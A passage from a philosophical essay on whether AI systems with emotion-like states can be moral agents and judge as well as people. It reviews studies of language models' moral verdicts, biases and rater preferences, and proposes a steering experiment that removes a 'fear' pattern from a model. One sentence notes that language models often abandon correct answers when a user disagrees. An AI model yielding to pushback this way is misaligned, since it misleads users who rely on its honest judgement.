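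But Otto's lack of guilt is not a reason to deny that he made a judgement. The eight-year-old judged that it was cruel to exclude her classmate, and we do not hold her fully responsible for much. If Otto could not judge because only responsible agents can, then she could not judge either. Véliz also worries that calling machines moral agents would let the people who built them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about how we assign blame, but it has no bearing on what Otto can do, and Cowie's reasons for holding builders responsible do not depend on denying that machines can judge.

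### Moral agency by degrees

Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, allows that a machine can be a moral agent without being responsible. She thinks agency comes in degrees, depending on how intelligent a system is and how far it can work without outside intervention. A chess program is already a simple agent. It picks out the relevant information and chooses moves that help it win, and its programmers cannot predict its moves.

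She calls a machine a moral agent in a functional sense when it does something similar with moral information. It must recognise which features of a situation are morally relevant, and respond because of them. She places such machines between Kant's person who acts out of duty and his shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. Unlike the shopkeeper, the machine applies a moral norm. But it has no will, and no inclinations that could conflict with the norm.

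Misselhorn describes a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. To be a full moral agent, it would also need consciousness, intentionality (the ability to have thoughts about things), free will, and the capacity for critical reflection. She notes that machines so far feel neither compassion nor guilt, and concludes that AI systems have agency without responsibility.

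This scale fits many existing machines, but it is unclear where Otto belongs on it. He can reflect critically on his decisions and has conflicting inclinations, since one state pushes him towards the phone and another holds him back, but he lacks consciousness. Misselhorn groups several missing capacities together, so we cannot tell from her view how much of the gap between functional and full moral agency comes from the lack of feeling.

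She also thinks that functional agency depends on human interpretation. If people died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to read the pixels on its screen as an offer of help. The last surviving human would still be a full moral agent. This is plausible for the chatbot, but a robot might go on feeding a cat after its owner had died, giving the cat more food when it got thin and stopping when it was sick. The cat's hunger would explain the robot's behaviour even with nobody there to interpret it. If a machine's emotion-like states guide its choices in this way, the machine has those states whether or not anyone describes it as having them.

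### Psychopathic robots and convincing ones

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thought that if morality depends on emotions, we cannot build moral robots, because robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, and it is not clear how we could find out if they did. At most, we could program them to follow rules. He thought such robots would be like psychopaths, and dangerous because they would not be full moral agents.

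The comparison with psychopaths is only partly right. Psychopaths can usually tell which acts are wrong, so resembling them would not show that a robot is unable to judge. They are dangerous because they want things, such as money or excitement, and other people's distress does little to stop them. Lacking remorse does not by itself make a machine dangerous, since a locked pill dispenser has no remorse either. The comparison suits a machine that pursues its own goals and has nothing to restrain it.

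Coeckelbergh then suggested that we might build robots that learned to appear emotional and fully moral. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because people rely on appearances with one another too. Nadia's employer has seen her expression, heard what she says and noticed how she treats people, but he has never observed her compassion directly.

A skilled human deceiver is a test of this idea. Martin, a charming neighbour, visits the woman every afternoon, frets about her pills and weeps when she is ill, because he hopes she will leave him her house. For a year, nobody can tell him from a true friend. When her daughter finds out, she will say that he never cared, not that he has stopped caring. People have to rely on appearances, as Coeckelbergh says, but they treat them as evidence of something else and can discover that the evidence was misleading.

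Coeckelbergh could rightly point out that Martin is hiding a plan, whereas a robot might be hiding only a lack of feeling. Otto would be deceiving the woman if he told her that he was sad, but unlike Martin, he acts out of concern for her safety even when nobody is watching. However, Otto has states that play the role of emotion, whereas a robot that only looks worried does not.

Appearances can also lead people to blame the wrong party. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven objects. Everyone found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so it had not made any judgement for which it could be accountable, but 71 per cent of the participants thought it was acting by itself. Afterwards, 65 per cent held it at least partly accountable,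 whereas nobody said the same of a vending machine.

Martin's case also shows that a display of emotion reveals little about someone's moral judgement. He knows that he is wronging the woman, understands why, and is entirely to blame. He lacks only the sympathy he displays. Language models have learned how a caring person sounds from an enormous amount of human writing, so their tone is especially weak evidence of what guides them. Claude's reasoning suggests this too, since it sounded calm even when the model was steered towards desperation.

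## Whether the judgements would be as good as human ones

Later events can show whether a weather forecast was right, but they can't settle whether the care assistant should have kept the woman's secret. Keeping it could have been right even if the woman dies, or reckless even if she lives. Assessing the fourth premise, that judgements based on emotion-like states can be as good as human ones, therefore requires some other way of telling good judgements from bad.

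How well a model does on the trolley dilemmas depends on the standard chosen. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking two OpenAI models for advice 1,000 times each. The model o1-mini recommended diverting the trolley 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley 41.5 per cent of the time and never recommended pushing the man. A strict utilitarian would say that o1-mini did better on both dilemmas, while someone who thinks killing is always wrong would say that GPT-4o did. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man, so if the aim is to match them, o1-mini did better on the first dilemma and GPT-4o on the second.

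### Agreement with people and with experts

The easiest measure is how often a machine gives the same verdict as people. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. Pairs of people agreed about as often, so on this measure the models did roughly as well as another person would.

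But the majority can be wrong. A machine that matched Huck Finn's neighbours would have approved of slavery. Machidon and colleagues also drew on only five people, all from a broadly Central European background, and they treat the majority verdict as a point of comparison, not the moral truth.

Experts might be a better standard, but they disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would predict what its trainer would say. Moral Coppélia had a similar limit, because Buchanan and Brock supplied the right answers in its six cases.

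*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible. But ethicists can usefully judge the quality of an answer without agreeing on the verdict. Two ethicists might disagree about whether to keep the woman's secret but agree that an answer was poor because it didn't address whether she understood the risk.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

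The same answer from a machine can score well on one measure and badly on another. In one of Machidon and colleagues' cases, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. But two of the people said the theft was irrelevant to whether he had to pay, whereas every model classified the excuse as morally wrong.

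The people's reason seems better, because the driver owes the toll no matter who owns the car. The difference could also affect later verdicts. If the next driver said he didn't have to pay because he had borrowed the car from his sister, a judge who had only been reacting to the theft might accept the excuse.

The same thing happened in many other cases about excuses. People most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9 per cent of their answers), while the three leading models most often called it morally wrong (57 per cent). The moral principle people mentioned most often in these cases was keeping promises, which the models mentioned much less.

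But people's reasons also varied a lot. In everyday cases, the principles two people chose overlapped by 0.42 on average, where 1 means they chose exactly the same ones. The overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between the leading models. So a model's reasons were not much further from a typical person's than another person's would be, but three models would give less varied reasons than three people. Both models and people may also give reasons that differ from whatever produced their verdicts.

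Another approach is to mark reasons against a philosopher's list of points that a good answer should cover. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that models covered many more of the philosophers' points when they wrote such lists themselves than when they gave an ordinary answer. GPT-5.4 captured 88 per cent in its lists and 68 per cent in its answers. Some of the gap came from the philosophers' lists, 44 per cent of which broke the benchmark's rule that they should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

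However, the lists written by a tiny model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81 per cent of the points, almost as many as those of the leading models. Its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent. The test therefore probably measures knowledge of what people consider relevant more than judgement. A student nurse could memorise every consideration that bears on confidentiality and still not see which matters most when she opens the sewing box.

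### Changes that should and should not matter

Consistency is a useful test because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. Suppose someone asks a model, "Should I keep my friend's secret?" and the answer is no. They then ask, "Should I tell anyone the secret?" and the answer is no again. At least one of these answers must be wrong, whether or not the secret should be kept.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and reported a second study with 490 people. Most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. According to PsyPost, both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas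 and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

The models did better than the human participants in one respect, by being more altruistic in dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the greater good. But a model loses nothing by recommending a sacrifice, and people might also be more generous when deciding what somebody else should give up.

Irrelevant emotional material can affect models as well. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models. Unpleasant passages made one of the small models, Gemma 3 4B, more likely to call everyday acts wrong, by 48 percentage points compared with no passage and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

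In easy dilemmas, unpleasant passages reduced another small model's probability of choosing the moral option by 30 percentage points. But most of that drop had little to do with emotion, since no model did more than 9 points worse after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. Actual bad smells seem to have almost no effect on people's verdicts, so these small models were probably worse than people at ignoring unpleasant distractions.

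A good judge must also respond to details that matter, and people disagree about which ones those are. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule to help someone. They then changed one detail at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly (with phrases such as "terrified screams"), or making the victims members of the agent's family.

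Most models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and reacted most to the benefits. The 132 people in a smaller survey reacted most to family (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11), then to the benefits (8). Even if a model agreed with people about the original dilemmas, its judgements did not necessarily shift when theirs did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people in half of the 20 cases, but its reactions to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at only 0.20. An older, much smaller model agreed with them in only 35 per cent of cases, but its correlation was 0.61.

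The smaller model was not clearly the better judge. The screams did not change what was at stake, so someone who ignored them may have been fairer to victims who suffer quietly. But a reader who skimmed over the word "injured" may have taken the injury seriously only after reading about the screams. Sensitivity to emotional details can therefore be either a bias or a way of understanding the case, and we cannot tell which by comparing models with people.

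### What raters prefer

Researchers have also asked people to rate moral answers without saying who wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 students to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best answer for each act, paired it with GPT-4's first attempt, and showed the pairs to 286 American adults.

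Participants thought GPT-4's answers were more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, and agreed with them more. The preference was modest. On agreement, the typical participant chose GPT-4's answer only two more times in ten than the student's. Nobody had yet told them that a computer was involved, and only seven people guessed.

The answers did not differ reliably in how compassionate or emotional they seemed. But when the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 68 per cent of participants said at least once that they had recognised it because it was more rational or less emotional. They may have been relying on their idea of what a computer sounds like. Still, 80 per cent identified the computer's answer correctly more than half the time.

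The study compares explanations more than verdicts, because almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to rob people at gunpoint. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, though no more nuanced. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024) describes an earlier comparison with GPT-4. Online participants, business students, and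 a panel of academics and clergy judged the advice, and the study found no significant difference in how useful they thought it was.

These dilemmas were much harder than the robbery, so the results are more impressive. But high ratings do not make advice correct. If the raters preferred GPT-4o's advice, the reason may be that it was better, or that Appiah told people things they did not want to hear. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every cold might get better reviews than one who refuses. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urges caution about such tests because the questions are so difficult.

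We also can't learn from these comparisons what emotion contributed to the judgements. GPT-4 may have had emotion-like states when it wrote about the robbery, and some of the students may have been only bored. Saim and Jiang's study did vary emotion, but it varied the narrator's rather than the judge's.

### The case for an unemotional judge

Some people think a machine would judge better without anything like emotion, because emotion makes people judge badly. Compassion, for example, responds poorly to the number of people suffering. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, asks why decent people so often ignore genocide, as they did in Rwanda, where 800,000 people died in about a hundred days. He argues that our feelings evolved to deal with visible dangers to ourselves and those around us. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life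 for one suffering man, yet talked impersonally about a nuclear war that might kill a hundred million.

Compassion may start to fade with the second victim. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to help a hungry seven-year-old girl, a hungry nine-year-old boy, or both. They offered 37.7 crowns on average for one child and 26.3 for two. They also felt less positive about giving to two, which seemed to explain the difference. When other students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 crowns, a difference that was not statistically significant on the usual two-sided test. Still, people who care about both children have no good reason to give less when a second one needs help.

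The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out a few people and leaves everyone else in the dark. He and Prinz both argue that it favours people who are close or similar to us. A nurse who shares a surname and home town with one patient may find his pain easier to imagine, and may spend longer with him than with a patient who needs her more. Neither Bloom nor Prinz recommends judging without emotion, though. Bloom prefers compassion, by which he means concern for people without sharing their feelings, and wants reason to guide it. Prinz thinks that moral judgements consist of other emotions, such as anger and guilt. Their objections therefore apply to a machine that mirrors people's distress, but not to one that is alarmed when someone is in danger.

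The ethicist Matthew Butkus asks a more general question: whether we should want machines to think more like us, since that might give them our faults. He points out that human thinking developed through social life, which left people afraid of exclusion, inclined to favour their own group, and prone to go along with it. A machine that did not mind the daughter's temper would not keep quiet about the pills to avoid a scene. But Butkus also thinks that a purely rational agent might approve of terrible things, such as experimenting on people against their will for the benefit of the majority. His argument is a good reason not to copy all of our emotional habits, but it doesn't show that an agent would judge better without any.

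Removing emotion would not remove every bias either. A tendency to say "no" however someone words the question has no obvious emotional source, and people did not share it, even though they have emotions.

### What such a judge might miss

Emotion helps people notice what matters. Slovic documents its failures, but he also writes that "without affect, information lacks meaning" and will not influence people's decisions. This is probably too strong, since an actuary can set a fair premium without feeling anything about the customers. But his own example of Rwanda supports the general point. People ignored the deaths there because they felt too little, and feeling nothing is unlikely to have made them respond better.

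In the woman's flat, the assistant sees the post, a pair of slippers, a half-eaten sandwich and a sewing box full of pills. The assistant's alarm draws her attention to the pills. A machine might not need alarm to notice them, because it could check every object against the medical records. But it could not check everything that might matter, such as whether the woman stopped humming last week, so it would still need some way to decide where to look.

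Emotion can also protect people from bad arguments. Suppose the daughter tells the assistant that her mother is old and often unhappy, that the drug only delays the inevitable, and that the kindest thing would be to say nothing and let nature take its course. A tired assistant might not be able to say which step is wrong, but her horror at the conclusion would give her a reason to recheck the argument. She might then realise that nobody had asked what the mother wanted. Language models often give up correct answers when someone disagrees with them, so a similar reaction might help them.

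But people can still feel horror after accepting a good argument, like the man who believed in racial equality but felt revulsion when a black neighbour ate with him. The assistant should therefore treat her horror as a reason to check the argument again, and be prepared to find nothing wrong with it.

A third reply is that people can educate their emotions. Västfjäll and colleagues reversed the fading of compassion by describing several children as a single unit. But someone chose that description because they already believed that several children matter more than one. Slovic similarly concludes that moral argument and international law must make up for what people fail to feel. In both cases, people used reasoning to find where their feelings had gone wrong, which they could not have done by consulting the same feelings again.

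An artificial judge could start with some advantages over a human one. Its builders could make its alarm grow with the number of people in danger, whereas human compassion does not. They could also check whether it reacted equally to patients of different races, and correct it if not. But a language model learns from what people have written, including millions of moving stories about one child and very few about a hundred thousand, so it might well pick up our numbness to large numbers.

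### An experiment to isolate emotion

To find out whether emotion-like states improve a machine's judgements, researchers would need to compare the same machine with and without them. Sauter and Schirmer came closest to this. In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they identified how the model's internal state differed when it read a dilemma with vivid suffering and when it read the dilemma without it. By adding or subtracting this difference, they could make the model more or less sensitive to the suffering.

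However, the pattern they used may not have been an emotion. They calculated it by giving more weight to dilemmas where the vivid details had made the model more willing to break the rule, so it may partly have represented a willingness to break rules. When they subtracted enough of it, the model became stricter than it had been without the vivid details. The altered model also scored about 1 to 3 percentage points lower on a standard set of moral questions and on tests of general knowledge and language. But since the pattern may not have been an emotion, we can learn little from this small drop about what emotion contributes to moral judgement.

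A more direct experiment could use a capable language model and the pattern for fear. The researchers would give the same cases to five versions of the model:

1. The ordinary model, whose fear pattern rises and falls as usual.
2. A model in which they hold the fear pattern close to zero.
3. A model in which the fear pattern takes the strength it had in some other case, so that the model is as fearful as usual on average but often about the wrong things.
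4. A model without the fear pattern that instead gets a written note, such as "Stopping this drug suddenly is dangerous."
5. A model from which they remove an equally large but randomly chosen part of its activity.

The fifth version is necessary because almost any interference could make a model worse. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses this kind of control. It removes the part of a model's activity that represents emotions, and compares the result with fifty separate removals of random parts of the same size. Only the loss of accuracy beyond that caused by the random removals counts as an effect of removing emotion.

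Removing a pattern cleanly may be hard. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tried to remove the patterns that represent different kinds of value, then compared models' moral ratings with people's. Removal did not work reliably, so the researchers reversed the patterns instead. Reversal would not be good enough here, because a model with reversed fear might be unusually relaxed, and relaxation also affects what models do.

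The cases would come in pairs. In some pairs, the difference should affect the judgement, for example whether the pills the woman hides are for her heart or are only vitamins, whether she understands the risk or has forgotten it, or whether one resident of a care home is in danger or eight are. In other pairs, it should have no effect, for example whether she hides the pills on a Monday or a Tuesday, whether the flat smells of bleach or of bread, or whether the question is about keeping the secret or about telling.

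The researchers would also have carers and members of the public judge the same cases, since otherwise they could not tell whether any version did as well as a person. An editor could then make the answers similar in length and style, and ethicists who did not know the source of each answer could mark the reasons.

Finally, the researchers would ask every version factual questions, such as what happens when someone suddenly stops taking the drug. If the model without fear no longer answered that stopping was dangerous, they would have removed information along with the emotion. If it still answered correctly, but treated the heart pills and the vitamins alike when deciding about the secret, the fear they removed had probably contributed to its judgements.

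The written note would help to show how fear had been contributing to the model's judgement. If the note restored the judgement, fear had mainly been drawing attention to the danger, as Brady thinks emotions do, and a simple warning system might replace it. If the note did not help, fear had been contributing something else, perhaps by affecting how the model weighed the danger against the woman's wish for secrecy.

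The results might still conflict. Without fear, the model might answer more consistently when someone reworded the question, but be slower to detect that eight residents were at risk. The researchers would then have to decide which mistake was worse. In a care home, most people would probably accept some inconsistency to avoid missing the danger. They might prefer consistency in a court, where two defendants could get different verdicts because of how a lawyer phrased a question.
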